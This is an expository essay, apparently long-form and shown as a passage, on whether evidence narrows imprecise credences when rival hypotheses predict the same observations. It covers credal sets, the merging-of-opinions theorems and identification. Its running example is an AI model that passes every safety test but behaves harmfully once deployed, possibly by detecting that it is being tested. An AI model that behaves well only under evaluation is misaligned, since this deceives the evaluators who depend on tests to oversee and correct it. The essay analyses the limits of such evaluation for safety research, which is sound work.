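# Whether evidence can narrow imprecise credences over hypotheses that predict the same observations

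## Interval credences and hypotheses that predict the same observations

An imprecise credence is a range of probabilities that a person assigns to a proposition instead of one exact number. Philosophers and statisticians use such ranges when the evidence seems too weak to justify a single value. The hope that more evidence will narrow the range is hardest to defend when rival hypotheses predict the same evidence. For example, a developer puts a new AI model through a long series of safety tests, and the model passes them all. A benign model would have passed, but so would a harmful model that behaves well under test and does damage only once people are using it. Suppose an evaluator initially gave that kind of harmful model a probability between 5 and 20 per cent. Should passing the tests narrow that range?

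Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, observes that developers currently treat a model's good behaviour on a finite set of tests as evidence of its underlying dispositions, and that researchers have rarely asked formally whether such tests could determine those dispositions. The question is older than AI, and most of the tools for answering it come from the philosophy of probability.

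### Credences, odds and credal sets

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). On the Bayesian view a reasonable person's credences obey the laws of probability and change by a single rule: on learning some evidence, the person's new credence in a hypothesis is the old credence in it conditional on that evidence. For two rival hypotheses the rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are just one probability divided by the other:

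posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Suppose an urn holds either ninety black marbles and ten white ones, or fifty of each, and someone thinks the two equally likely, so the prior odds are 1. They draw a marble at random, and it is black. The probability of drawing black is 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.5 under the second, so the likelihood ratio is 1.8. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 1.8 to 1, which raises the credence in the first hypothesis from 0.5 to about 0.64. The evidence affects this calculation only through the likelihood ratio, so two people who agree about what each hypothesis predicts will multiply their odds by the same number, whatever their prior odds.

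Someone who cannot defend any particular starting probability function can keep a set of them, called a credal set, which represents their imprecise credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this set to a committee in which every member has a full set of precise opinions. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, adds that the committee decides unanimously. If all the members put a proposition above 0.5, the person is more confident than not that it is true. If the members split, there is no fact about which way the person leans.

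The standard way to update a committee is memberwise conditioning, which applies Bayes' rule to each member separately and collects the results. If the members' credences in the mostly black filling run from 0.2 to 0.5, then after one black draw they run from about 0.31 to 0.64, which is slightly wider. After ten black draws in a row, with the marble returned to the urn each time, they run from about 0.989 to 0.997. The range nearly closes because the draws multiply every member's odds by the same large number, which pushes every credence close to 1. The highest odds are still four times the lowest, as they were before any draws.

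According to the Stanford entry, summarizing a credal set as a range loses information. Its example is an urn of ninety marbles, thirty of them red and the other sixty blue or yellow in some unknown proportion. The credence that a randomly drawn marble will be blue ranges from 0 to 2/3, and so does the credence that it will be yellow. The ranges alone don't show that these two credences add up to exactly 2/3 in every member of the set, and so can't both be near 2/3 at once.

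### The case for holding a range

Imprecise credences need defending, because 0.5 is always available as a neutral answer. The best-known argument for them comes from James Joyce, and Vallinder illustrates it in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* with three urns of a hundred marbles each. The first urn is known to hold fifty black and fifty white marbles. In the second, every marble is black or white, but the ratio is undisclosed. There is no information about the colours of the marbles in the third. For each urn, how confident should someone be that a random draw will be black?

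With the known mix the answer is 0.5, and hardly anyone disputes it. Many people also answer 0.5 for the unknown mix, using the principle of indifference, on which credence should be spread equally over possibilities that there is no reason to tell apart. The problem is that the result depends on how the possibilities are listed. For the urn of unknown colours, indifference gives black a credence of 0.5 if the possibilities are "black" and "not black", but 1/11 if they are the eleven basic colour words of English, even though the urn and the lack of evidence are the same in both cases.

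Joyce thinks that even a reliable method for choosing the right list would not fix the principle's real fault, which is that it always delivers a precise number. In his view, someone whose credence about the urn with the unknown mix is exactly 0.5 is acting as if they had evidence that they lack. A precise number also hides a difference that seems worth recording, which the Stanford entry describes as the difference between the balance of evidence (which way it points) and its weight (how much of it there is). A precise Bayesian assigns 0.5 to heads both for a coin known to be fair, which someone has watched through a hundred tosses, and for a coin of wholly unknown bias. A credal set can represent the difference by containing only 0.5 for the fair coin and every value from 0 to 1 for the unknown coin.

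Joyce holds that the credal set should contain the probability functions compatible with the evidence and no others, so the evidence determines how wide the range should be. One of his own cases shows that a precise credence can be right even when the chances are unknown. An urn contains coins of unknown bias, but for every coin that leans toward heads there is another that leans equally toward tails. Someone picks a coin at random. The chance of heads on that coin could be anything, but the right credence in heads is exactly 0.5 because the opposite biases balance out. Evidence can also rule out extreme credences when no chances are known. Vallinder gives the example of a friend who loves spicy food and has eaten phaal, a very hot curry, with him a few times in the past year. A credence of 0.001 that the friend will have phaal tonight seems too low, and 0.9 seems too high.

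Opinions about a new AI model are more like the curry example than any of the urn examples. Nobody knows the chance that a given training process yields a model that is harmful only in deployment. An evaluator may still have grounds for excluding very high and very low values but none for choosing among the rest, and a range from 0.05 to 0.20 describes that position. It matters that the range stops short of 0 and 1, because Vallinder argues that Joyce's standard, taken strictly, admits so many functions that the resulting credences would often never narrow, however much evidence arrived, a problem known as belief inertia.

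Precise Bayesians reject the whole line of argument. In *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga opposes Joyce's claim that imprecise credences "are the proper response to unspecific evidence". Carr replies that the endpoints of a range are as arbitrary as a single number, since anyone who objects to 0.5 must explain why the range stops at 0.8 and not at 0.80001. She argues that thin evidence calls at most for uncertainty about which credence to have, and that a person can express this uncertainty with precise credences.

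The point about endpoints is fair, and it applies to 0.05 and 0.20 as much as to any others. But the problem of narrowing remains even if Carr is right. A panel of precise Bayesians might read the same files on a model and come away with different priors. Their opinions would also form a spread, and one could ask whether a clean test record should narrow it. The arithmetic is the same whether the credences in the set represent one person's state of mind or the opinions of several people.

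### What it means to predict the same observations

Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent, relative to a given set of observations, when they give the same probability to every outcome in that set. Santos-Grueiro applies this idea to AI testing using an evaluation regime, which is a finite protocol of tests and the records it can produce. Two hypotheses about a model are equivalent under the regime if they assign the same probability to every data set the tests could yield.

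This is a stronger condition than agreement with the observed results. A model that fails one test in ten will still pass ten in a row about 35 per cent of the time. The hypothesis that a model fails at this rate is therefore compatible with a clean record of ten tests, but it is not equivalent to the hypothesis that the model never fails, because the clean record is much less probable under it. Equivalence also depends on what the evaluators record. Santos-Grueiro allows the data to be full transcripts or only aggregate scores, and two models with noticeably different transcripts could produce identical scores.

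Whether two hypotheses are equivalent depends on which observations are in the stated set. At one extreme, they can be equivalent under every possible observation. The standard example is the hypothesis that the world came into existence five minutes ago, complete with fossils and memories of a longer past. No experiment can distinguish this from the hypothesis that the world is much older, so any good reason to dismiss it must be something other than a failed prediction.

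Hypotheses that are equivalent only under the tests are a more practical worry. The benign model and the model that is harmful only in deployment are one such pair. Santos-Grueiro stresses that two hypotheses can agree on every interaction inside the evaluation regime and diverge without limit outside it. The harmful model need not be scheming. It might have overfitted to regularities in the tests and behave badly when those are missing, or it might pick up cues that it is being tested and use them to pursue different aims in different settings. Observations outside the evaluation regime could distinguish a benign model from a harmful one, starting with what the model does in deployment, but by then some of the harm may have happened.

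The tests are still useful, as Santos-Grueiro says explicitly. They catch concrete failures and put empirical bounds on how a model behaves under the conditions tested. They identify an equivalence class, which is a group of hypotheses that predict the same observations, and they can shift credence from one class to another. Such a shift does not settle the within-class odds, which are the odds between two hypotheses in the same class.

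Hypotheses that predict almost the same observations are easy to mistake for ones that predict exactly the same observations. For example, a harmful model might fail one test in ten thousand, while a benign model never fails. Each pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9999 for the harmful model against the benign one, and after a hundred tests an evaluator could hardly tell this from a ratio of 1. But the ratios multiply, so a long enough run of passes will count heavily against the harmful model, which no number of passes could do if each ratio were exactly 1.

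### A worked case with three hypotheses

In a simple numerical example, an evaluator considers three hypotheses about a model: it is benign (B), it is harmful only in deployment (H), or it is openly harmful and so sometimes fails tests (O). The figures are illustrative and do not come from a survey or audit.

| Hypothesis | Credence before testing | Probability of passing one test | Probability of passing n tests |
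|---|---|---|---|
| B (benign) | 0.30 to 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| H (harmful only in deployment) | 0.05 to 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| O (openly harmful) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9ⁿ |

Every member of the evaluator's credal set gives O exactly 0.5. The members differ only in how they divide the other half between H and B, so in the table a higher credence in H goes with an equally lower credence in B, as with blue and yellow in the urn of ninety marbles. A member that gives H 0.05 gives B 0.45, and a member that gives H 0.20 gives B 0.30. The odds of H against B therefore range from 1:9 to 2:3, a sixfold spread.

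Even so, before any testing starts, every committee member thinks that B is more probable than H, and that the model is more likely harmful than benign, since H and O together get between 0.55 and 0.70. The members also agree on what each hypothesis predicts, so they will all use the same likelihood ratios when results arrive.

The example makes two simplifying assumptions. First, the tests are independent given O, so passing one doesn't change an openly harmful model's chance of passing the next. Real test suites contain many similar items, and a model that passes one will tend to pass others like it. Second, a model passes each test with probability 1 under both B and H, which makes the two hypotheses exactly equivalent under the tests. Under these assumptions, an openly harmful model has about a 0.5 per cent chance of passing all fifty tests, while a model of either other kind is certain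 to pass them.

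## The view that enough evidence overcomes differences in priors

Suppose two people are watching someone flip a coin many times. One knows nothing about how the coin is weighted and treats every chance of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The other is fairly sure that it favours heads. Statisticians often write such opinions as Beta distributions. Beta(a, b) is a prior over the coin's chance of heads, and a and b behave like numbers of heads and tails that the person has already seen. The updating rule appears in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a free online lecture for economists: after k heads in n flips, the forecast of heads on the next flip is (a + k)/(a + b + n). Let the first person's prior be Beta(1,1) and the second's Beta(20,2). If exactly half of the flips land heads, their forecasts move like this:

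| Flips so far | Forecast from Beta(1,1) | Forecast from Beta(20,2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.909 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.781 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.574 |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.509 |
| 10,000 | 0.500 | 0.501 |

If someone's credal set contained just these two priors, the range would narrow from about forty percentage points to less than one after 500 heads in 1,000 flips.

Bayesianism lets people start from almost any prior, so critics have charged that it is too subjective to explain why scientists should ever agree. Bayesians have long used results of this kind to answer this charge. According to Nielsen's *Essays on Learning and Induction* (2019), the statistician Leonard Savage and his successors replied that shared evidence eventually removes the disagreement. Simon Huttegger, a philosopher who has extended their theorems, puts the hope strongly in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*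 (2015): "experience trumps any initial belief state".

### Savage's theorem and stable estimation

The oldest of these theorems is in Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Schervish and Seidenfeld (1990), in *An Approach to Consensus and Certainty with Increasing Evidence*, restate it with two conditions. First, the rival hypotheses are finite in number, and everyone agrees on which have probability zero. Second, everyone agrees on what each hypothesis predicts for a series of observations, different hypotheses make different predictions, and the observations are independent and identically distributed given each hypothesis. Under these conditions, everyone's credence in the true hypothesis goes to 1, so their opinions about the hypotheses converge.

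The urn from the previous section, whose marbles are either 90 or 50 per cent black, shows how. Each black draw multiplies the odds that the urn is mostly black by 1.8, and each white draw multiplies them by 0.2. If the urn is mostly black, fifty draws will typically yield about forty-five black marbles and five white ones, for a combined likelihood ratio of about 98 million. People who started with credences anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5 will all be within a ten-millionth of certainty that the urn is mostly black.

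The law of large numbers makes this reliable, because the average effect of a draw on the logarithm of the odds settles at a fixed positive value. Whichever hypothesis is true, the chance of converging on it is 1, and everyone who accepts the two conditions can agree on that in advance. Convergence requires distinct predictions, because if both fillings gave black the same probability, no draw would change the odds.

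Nobody ever has infinitely many observations, however. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Savage offered something more practical in *Bayesian Statistical Inference for Psychological Research* (1963), under the name of stable estimation. Suppose the unknown is a quantity, such as a coin's chance of heads. They asked three things of the data and the prior:

- The data favour some small region of values so strongly that the likelihood elsewhere is negligible.
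- The prior is nearly flat within that region.
- The prior is nowhere so much higher outside the region that it makes up for the low likelihood there.

The posterior is then close to the one that a flat prior would have given. Two people whose priors both meet the conditions will end up with nearly the same posterior, even if their priors differ greatly elsewhere. They can check this using the data they already have, without relying on what would happen in an infinite future. In a line that Nielsen quotes, the three authors call this approximate merging "one reason why empirical research is called 'objective'".

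Stable estimation also explains why the second forecaster still lags after 1,000 flips. With 500 heads, the data favour values from about 0.47 to 0.53, and the density of Beta(20,2) is far from flat there, rising almost ninefold. After 100,000 flips the favoured interval would run from about 0.497 to 0.503, and the density would rise by only a quarter. A milder prior such as Beta(2,2) varies by less than one per cent even across the 1,000-flip interval. How much evidence is enough therefore depends on how steep the prior is over the values the data favour.

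### Merging without a shared list of hypotheses

Savage's theorem requires independent observations and a finite list of hypotheses. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins dropped both requirements in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). Their theorem concerns two probability functions, P and Q, over infinite sequences of observations. The main assumption is that Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. If P and Q are both updated on the same growing record, their forecasts of the entire future sequence converge with probability 1 according to Q. If P is also absolutely continuous with respect to Q, the forecasts converge with probability 1 according to P too.

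The theorem measures disagreement by total variation distance, the largest gap between the two probabilities for any event. This measure is demanding because it covers events that depend on the whole infinite future. After 1,000 flips, the two coin forecasters differ by only 0.009 about the next flip. But the first gives a probability of about 0.40 that the long-run share of heads will exceed 0.504, and the second gives about 0.62, so their total variation distance is still about 0.22. QuantEcon found a similar lag in a simulation with the priors Beta(1,8) and Beta(8,1) and a coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time. After 600 flips, the distance had fallen from 0.99 to 0.23, while the forecasts for the next flip were only about 0.01 apart.

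The proof uses a ratio: the probability that Q gave to the whole record so far, divided by the probability that P gave to it. According to P, the expected value of this ratio after the next observation equals its present value. This makes the ratio a martingale, and a martingale that never falls below zero converges to a limit with probability 1. If the ratio had settled while P and Q still disagreed sharply about some future event, learning whether the event happened would move the ratio again, because one of them would have predicted the outcome much better than the other. So once the ratio has settled, P and Q cannot disagree sharply about the future. Absolute continuity is needed to ensure that the limit is finite and, according to Q, above zero.

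In the coin example, the ratio settles at that of the two prior densities at the long-run frequency of heads. If that frequency is one half, the record's probability under Beta(20,2) ends up at about 0.0004 times its probability under Beta(1,1). The second forecaster's prior predicted the flips far worse, but this hardly affects later forecasts, because the ratio has stopped changing.

The result is different if Q gives probability 1 to the coin being exactly fair, while P is the uniform prior Beta(1,1). P gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly one half, so absolute continuity fails. If half of the flips land heads, the observed sequence is about 25 times as probable under Q as under P after 1,000 flips and about 252 times as probable after 100,000, and the ratio keeps growing. The total variation distance stays at its maximum of 1, yet the two forecasts for the next flip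 are practically the same. People can therefore agree about every observation they will make in the near future and still disagree completely about something that no finite record settles.

In a chapter written with Rush Stewart, Nielsen proves that when absolute continuity partly fails, two people's credences either merge or move to a distance of 1. For example, one person might give 0.5 to the coin's being exactly fair and spread the other 0.5 evenly over all possible chances of heads, while another holds the uniform prior. The first should be 50 per cent confident that they will merge and 50 per cent confident that the distance between them will go to 1. The second is certain that they will merge, because the uniform prior gives no probability to the coin's being exactly fair.

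Nielsen and Stewart conclude that the theorem's optimistic conclusion depends on an assumption, absolute continuity, that rationality does not require. They point out that credences of 0.99 and 0.01 in the same event are compatible with absolute continuity, but credences of 0.000001 and 0 are not. This counts against the claim that reasonable people must always converge. It matters less for the evaluator in the running example, because all the committee members give positive probability to the same three hypotheses and agree on what each one predicts.

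### Convergence to the truth, and who is certain of it

Inquirers' credences can merge without converging to the truth. In *Probabilities over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (1982), Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a theorem that covers both merging and convergence to the truth. They assigned probabilities to the sentences of a formal language and supposed that an inquirer learns, one after another, whether each sentence in some set of evidence sentences is true. Their crucial assumption is that the evidence sentences separate the possible worlds, meaning that for any two different worlds, at least one evidence sentence is true in one and false in the other. Under this assumption, with probability 1, the inquirer's credence in every sentence of the language converges to 1 if the sentence is true and to 0 if it is false. Two inquirers' credences also merge if they satisfy an absolute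 continuity condition like the one Blackwell and Dubins used.

Nielsen similarly assumes that the observations eventually settle every proposition the person has an opinion about. He calls this complete evidence and illustrates it with a coin. Flips can reveal the coin's long-run frequency of heads, but no sequence of flips can reveal that it is a nickel. If the person also has credences about the coin's denomination, the evidence is incomplete, and convergence to the truth about the flips does not guarantee convergence to the truth about the denomination.

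Even with complete evidence, the convergence has probability 1 only according to the inquirer's own prior. The philosopher Clark Glymour objected that the theorem shows only that rational Bayesians are certain they will find the truth, not that they will find it. John Earman, another philosopher, complained that "almost surely" can hide some unpleasant facts, since convergence may fail on many sequences as long as the inquirer's prior gives them probability 0.

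The complaint applies even to ordinary coins. As QuantEcon notes, if a coin's chance of heads is exactly 0.65, anyone with a Beta prior gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65, so the Blackwell-Dubins theorem does not apply to the coin's flips. But the Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that, under the true chance, each person's posterior comes close to the same bell curve around the observed frequency, so their opinions do merge. Defenders of the washing-out view can therefore answer Earman about the coin, but only by assuming that both people correctly model the flips as independent with a fixed chance of heads.

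Without such a model, guarantees are much harder to get. Nielsen proves that a Bayesian's credences are certain to settle, not just with probability 1, exactly when the prior probability of the accumulated evidence stays above some positive number. A long record of coin flips does not meet this condition, because any particular sequence becomes less probable as it grows.

### From two people to a credal set

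The theorems so far compare two opinions at a time, but a credal set may contain infinitely many. Isaac Levi, a philosopher who defended imprecise credences, recommended that people who disagree begin an inquiry with the set of all weighted averages of their opinions. He expected that ample data would typically shrink this set. Schervish and Seidenfeld proved a theorem that supports this expectation.

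They considered convex polytopes, which are sets with finitely many corners where every other member is a weighted average of the corners. If the members all agree about which events have probability zero, then with probability 1, according to every member, the whole set merges uniformly: for any distance, however small, there is a stage after which every pair of members is closer than that. The proof needs only one step beyond Blackwell and Dubins. Conditioning a weighted average of the corners produces a weighted average of the conditioned corners, though with different weights. So no two members can be further apart than the two most distant corners, and there are only finitely many pairs of corners to bring together.

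The corners of the evaluator's credal set are the members with the lowest and highest credence in H, and all the others lie between them. If the evidence makes those two members agree, all the members agree.

Uniform merging can fail for sets without finitely many corners, such as the set of all Beta priors. Any two of its members eventually agree about a coin, but after 500 heads in 1,000 flips, the member that started as Beta(1000000, 1) still forecasts heads with probability above 0.999. After any number of flips, some member's forecast has barely changed, and this problem becomes severe for very wide credal sets.

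Compact sets of priors are an intermediate case. Roughly, a set is compact if, for any small distance, every member is within that distance of one of finitely many members. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, report that uniform merging with probability 1 can fail even for these sets, though Schervish and Seidenfeld proved weaker kinds of merging for them. Priors that start close together may not stay close, because conditioning on something improbable under both can turn a slight difference into a large one.

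Stewart and Nielsen also extend the theorem to uncertain evidence. Suppose a grader reads an ambiguous transcript and concludes with probability 0.9 that the model passed the test. Ordinary Bayes' rule requires the grader to learn for certain whether the model passed, so the grader can use Richard Jeffrey's more general rule instead. It averages what the grader would believe after learning of a pass and after learning of a failure, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

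In the running example, a pass would lower the credence in O from 0.5 to about 0.47, and a failure would raise it to 1. Every member had assigned probability 0.95 to a pass, and the transcript lowers that probability, so the credence in O rises to about 0.53.

Stewart and Nielsen prove that a convex polytope still merges uniformly with probability 1 under Jeffrey's rule, given some further conditions. The members must adopt the same new probabilities for the evidence. Each member's present probabilities must equal its expected future probabilities. Updates must not give large probabilities to events whose prior probabilities were very small. A person whose credence in some event initially ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 could then end up with a single stable value, such as 0.8, instead of the certainty that conclusive evidence would bring.

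The first condition matters a good deal. Huttegger, who proved the corresponding result for pairs of opinions, distinguishes solid evidence from fluid evidence. With solid evidence, an experience gives everyone the same new probabilities for the evidence. With fluid evidence, it only shifts each person's old probabilities, so people with different priors end up with different probabilities even for what they have just observed. In that case, merging generally fails and disagreement can last.

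### Agreeing about the tests without agreeing about H

Now suppose the evaluator's evidence consists only of test results. Before any testing, every member of the committee gives the model a 0.95 probability of passing the first test, because each gives O a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 among hypotheses that predict a certain pass. After fifty passes, every member gives the next pass a probability of about 0.9995. At every stage, the members assign the same probability to every possible sequence of results. The total variation distance between their probabilities over test outcomes, which is the measure Blackwell and Dubins used, is therefore zero from the beginning, and Blackwell and Dubins's theorem holds trivially.

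They still disagree about H, because passing tests does not change the sixfold spread in their odds of H against B. The tests cannot settle whether the model is harmful only in deployment, just as flips cannot settle whether a coin is a nickel, so neither Nielsen's completeness assumption nor Gaifman and Snir's separation assumption holds. Savage's theorem does not apply either, because H and B make identical predictions. Stable estimation does not help, because the data favour neither H nor B over the other, so their relative odds depend only on the prior.

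The record of passes meets even Nielsen's demanding condition for credences to be certain to approach a limit. B and H have a combined credence of 0.5 and both predict an unbroken run of passes, so the prior probability of such a run never drops below 0.5. Every member's credence in H will therefore approach a limit, but the limit differs between members.

Something similar can happen in merging theory. The Blackwell-Dubins theorem assumes countable additivity, which means that for any infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Savage's axioms do not require this. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, show that without it, opinions can be absolutely continuous and still fail to merge. Two such opinions can give the same probability to every finite history and differ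 only about infinite ones, so whatever data arrive support both equally. This case is exotic in pure probability theory, but an evaluator who has only test results can face the same problem if a model behaves differently once people are using it.

The theorems can apply again if the shared evidence includes deployment, because B and H make different predictions about what happens there. The committee is a convex polytope whose members agree about which events are impossible. If they also agree about how H would behave and can all observe the results, Schervish and Seidenfeld's result applies and the committee will almost surely reach agreement.

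The difficulty is that the members may come to agree only because harm has occurred. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model of type H does visible harm in one use out of a thousand, that a benign model never does, and that testing has already ruled out O. If H is true, the first harmful act will settle the question for every member at once, after a thousand uses on average. If B is true, the range closes gradually and without harm, but the most suspicious member, whose odds on H start at 2:3, needs about 4,200 harmless uses to reach 1:99. Both routes could take much longer if harmful models waited for some rare opportunity, and the theorems put no limit on how long.

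### When people read the same signals differently

All this assumes that everyone agrees about what each hypothesis predicts. When people disagree about that, the same evidence can move their probabilities in opposite directions. Nielsen and Stewart give the example of two polling experts before a general election. Both learn who won each party's primary, and both apply Bayes' rule correctly. The first expert thinks that the first party chose its weaker candidate, and lowers the probability that the party will win the election from 5/12 to 1/3. The second expert thinks that it chose its stronger candidate, and raises the probability from 7/12 to 2/3.

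Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz argue in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016) that more data need not bring people with different priors into agreement if they are uncertain how to interpret the signals they receive. In a simplified case, two people want to know whether A or B is true, and each starts with a credence of 0.5 in A. An informant sends them a long series of reports, 80 per cent of which favour A. The informant might be reliable, with each report correct 80 per cent of the time, or contrary, with each report correct only 20 per cent of the time. So either A is true and the informant is reliable, or B is true and the informant is contrary. Both explanations predict the same stream of reports, so the reports cannot help the two people decide between them. If one person began 95 per cent confident that the informant was reliable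 and the other 60 per cent confident, they will end up with credences of 0.95 and 0.60 in A, and further reports will not bring them closer.

In the economists' own model, people are uncertain about the accuracy of the reports, which can take any value in a continuous range. The economists show that even a vanishingly small amount of this uncertainty can leave a large disagreement in the limit as evidence accumulates. The outcome depends on how quickly each person's probabilities fall off for accuracies far from the expected one. If they fall off slowly, people can continue to explain a surprising frequency of reports differently, and the disagreement can survive. If they fall off fast enough, the disagreement disappears as the uncertainty shrinks to zero.

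Defenders of merging can reply that none of this contradicts Blackwell and Dubins. The two people in the simplified case both expect 80 per cent of future reports to favour A, so their opinions have merged about everything the informant will ever tell them. They disagree about A because the reports alone cannot separate A from B. They can resolve this by getting evidence about the informant from somewhere else. If they ask the informant ten questions whose answers they already know, and the informant gets eight right, the likelihood ratio for reliability is about 4,100. Both will then be more than 99.9 per cent confident that the informant is reliable, and therefore that A is true.

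This is a good reply for most scientific instruments, which researchers can calibrate on known cases before using them on unknown ones. It relies on the informant being as accurate on the question that matters as on the known ones. The corresponding assumption for an AI model is that it behaves in deployment as it does when evaluators can check its answers, and H is the hypothesis that this assumption is false.

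## The view that equal predictions leave the interval unresolved

The convergence theorems need rival hypotheses to make different predictions. When two hypotheses predict the evidence equally well, the odds between them cannot move, and the proof takes one line. For any member p of a credal set, and any evidence E that is possible under both hypotheses, Bayes' rule gives

p(H | E) / p(B | E) = [p(H) / p(B)] × [p(E | H) / p(E | B)]

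If H and B give E the same probability, the last fraction is 1, so learning E doesn't change the member's odds. This is true of every member, so the range of odds doesn't change either. In the running example, the odds of H against B range from 1:9 to 2:3 at the start, and they still do after any number of passes.

The proof allows the members to assign different probabilities to the evidence. One member might give both kinds of model a probability of 1 of passing, and another might give both 0.99. The proof also doesn't require full observational equivalence, since only the probabilities of the actual record matter. Full equivalence would also guarantee, before any testing, that no possible record will change the odds. Uncertain evidence doesn't change the odds either. Jeffrey's rule averages over a pass and a failure, and a failure would rule out both H and B, so the average preserves the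 odds between them.

If the members agreed about the likelihoods, evidence that discriminates between H and B would also preserve the sixfold spread in the odds. But enough of it would push the credences all close to 0 or all close to 1, as in the urn example, and so narrow their range to almost nothing. Equal predictions multiply the odds by 1, so the credences don't change.

### The running example after fifty passes

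An openly harmful model has only about a 0.005 chance of passing all fifty tests, so the clean record has a probability of about 0.5026 under every member. Updating each member on the record means dividing by that number. The credence in O falls to about 0.005, and the credences in H and B almost double.

| Passes | Credence in O | Credence in H | Credence in harm (H or O) | Width of the range for harm |
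|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.050 to 0.200 | 0.550 to 0.700 | 0.150 |
| 10 | 0.259 | 0.074 to 0.297 | 0.333 to 0.555 | 0.222 |
| 20 | 0.108 | 0.089 to 0.357 | 0.198 to 0.465 | 0.267 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.099 to 0.398 | 0.105 to 0.403 | 0.298 |
| 100 | less than 0.001 | 0.100 to 0.400 | 0.100 to 0.400 | 0.300 |

The tests make every member much less worried about the model, but they also double the disagreement. Before testing, most of each member's credence in harm was in O, which the members agreed about. Passing results nearly eliminate O, and each member divides that credence between H and B in proportion to their prior credences in each. Almost all the remaining credence in harm is in H, which the members have disagreed about from the start.

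The range also widens when measured as the ratio of the highest odds to the lowest, so the widening isn't an artefact of using probabilities. Before testing, the members' odds of harm against no harm ran from about 1.2 to 2.3, less than a twofold spread. After fifty passes, they run from about 0.12 to 0.68, nearly a sixfold spread.

This is not dilation either, because in dilation the range widens whichever result arrives, whereas here a single failure would have taken every member's credence in harm to 1 and closed the range. Each member gives that outcome a probability of about 0.497. Fifty passes, which leave a width of 0.298, have a probability of about 0.503. The expected width after testing is therefore 0.15, the same as the present width. More generally, if any two members agree about how probable each result is, the gap between their credences, averaged over the possible results,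 equals the gap today, counting a reversal as negative, so they can't expect testing to bring them closer on average.

The width of the interval is a poor measure of what the tests achieved, though, because the highest credence in harm fell from 0.70 to about 0.40. Whether the remaining disagreement matters depends on the decision. Suppose a developer will release the model only if the credence in harm is below 0.5. At first, no member's credence is low enough. The least suspicious member's credence falls below 0.5 after three passes and the most suspicious member's after sixteen, so all members support release well before fifty passes. If the threshold is 0.25 instead, all members oppose release at first, but after fifty passes some support it and others don't, and further passes will not resolve the disagreement.

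The following equation shows why the range stops where it does:

p(H | E) = p(H or B | E) × p(H | H or B)

The passes raise the first factor from 0.5 to about 0.995, and it cannot go above 1. The second factor is a member's credence in H assuming the model is not openly harmful. It ranges from 0.1 to 0.4 both before and after the tests.

### Unidentified parameters

Statisticians call this the problem of identification. A parameter is identified if different values of it always imply different probabilities for the data. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, state the general result that, given the value of the identified parameter, the data contain no further information about an unidentified one, so its prior and posterior are the same.

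For example, suppose a pollster asks a random sample of voters whether they support a proposal, and 48 per cent answer yes, 32 per cent answer no and 20 per cent refuse to answer. A larger sample would estimate these shares more precisely, but it would not reveal what the refusers think. If they all oppose the proposal, 48 per cent of voters support it, and if they all favour it, 68 per cent do. The interval from 0.48 to 0.68 is the identified set, which contains every level of support that would remain possible even with unlimited data of this kind.

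Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, propose a way of using credal sets for such problems. They write θ for the full description of the situation, which in the poll includes the refusers' opinions, and φ for the part that fixes the probabilities of the data, which is the three shares. Two values of θ are observationally equivalent exactly when they have the same φ. The posterior for θ then splits into two parts:

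π(θ | data) = ∫ π(θ | φ) π(φ | data) dφ

The posterior is an average of the priors for θ given φ, weighted by the posterior for φ. The data change the weights but not the prior for θ given φ, because every θ with the same φ makes the data equally probable. Giacomini and Kitagawa call the prior for φ the revisable part of the prior, and the prior for θ given φ the unrevisable part. In the running example, φ is the equivalence class, either {B, H} or {O}, and the unrevisable part is the credence of 0.1 to 0.4 in H given {B, H}.

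A researcher with a single prior has to choose its unrevisable part, and no data will correct a bad choice. A pollster who thinks every level of support among the refusers is equally likely will end up, with unlimited data, 90 per cent sure that overall support is between 0.49 and 0.67. Another, who began 90 per cent sure that between 55 and 65 per cent of refusers favour the proposal, will end up with an interval from 0.59 to 0.61. Both intervals exclude values that the poll cannot rule out. Giacomini and Kitagawa cite an earlier proof by Hyungsik Roger Moon and Frank Schorfheide that Bayesian intervals tend to end up inside the identified set in this way.

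### How far unlimited data narrow the range

Giacomini and Kitagawa keep a single prior for φ but allow every prior for θ given φ that assigns probability 1 to the values of θ compatible with that φ. They need only one prior for φ because its influence disappears as the data grow. They then apply Bayes' rule to each prior in the class, which is memberwise conditioning.

The class is very large, but the range of its posterior probabilities is easy to calculate. The lowest posterior probability that any member assigns to a claim equals the posterior probability that the claim holds throughout the identified set, because wherever the set contains an exception, some member assigns all its conditional probability to that exception. The highest is the posterior probability that the claim holds somewhere in the identified set. After a very large poll, every member would assign a probability close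 to 1 to the claim that more than 45 per cent of voters favour the proposal, but the probabilities for the claim that a majority favour it would range from about 0 to about 1.

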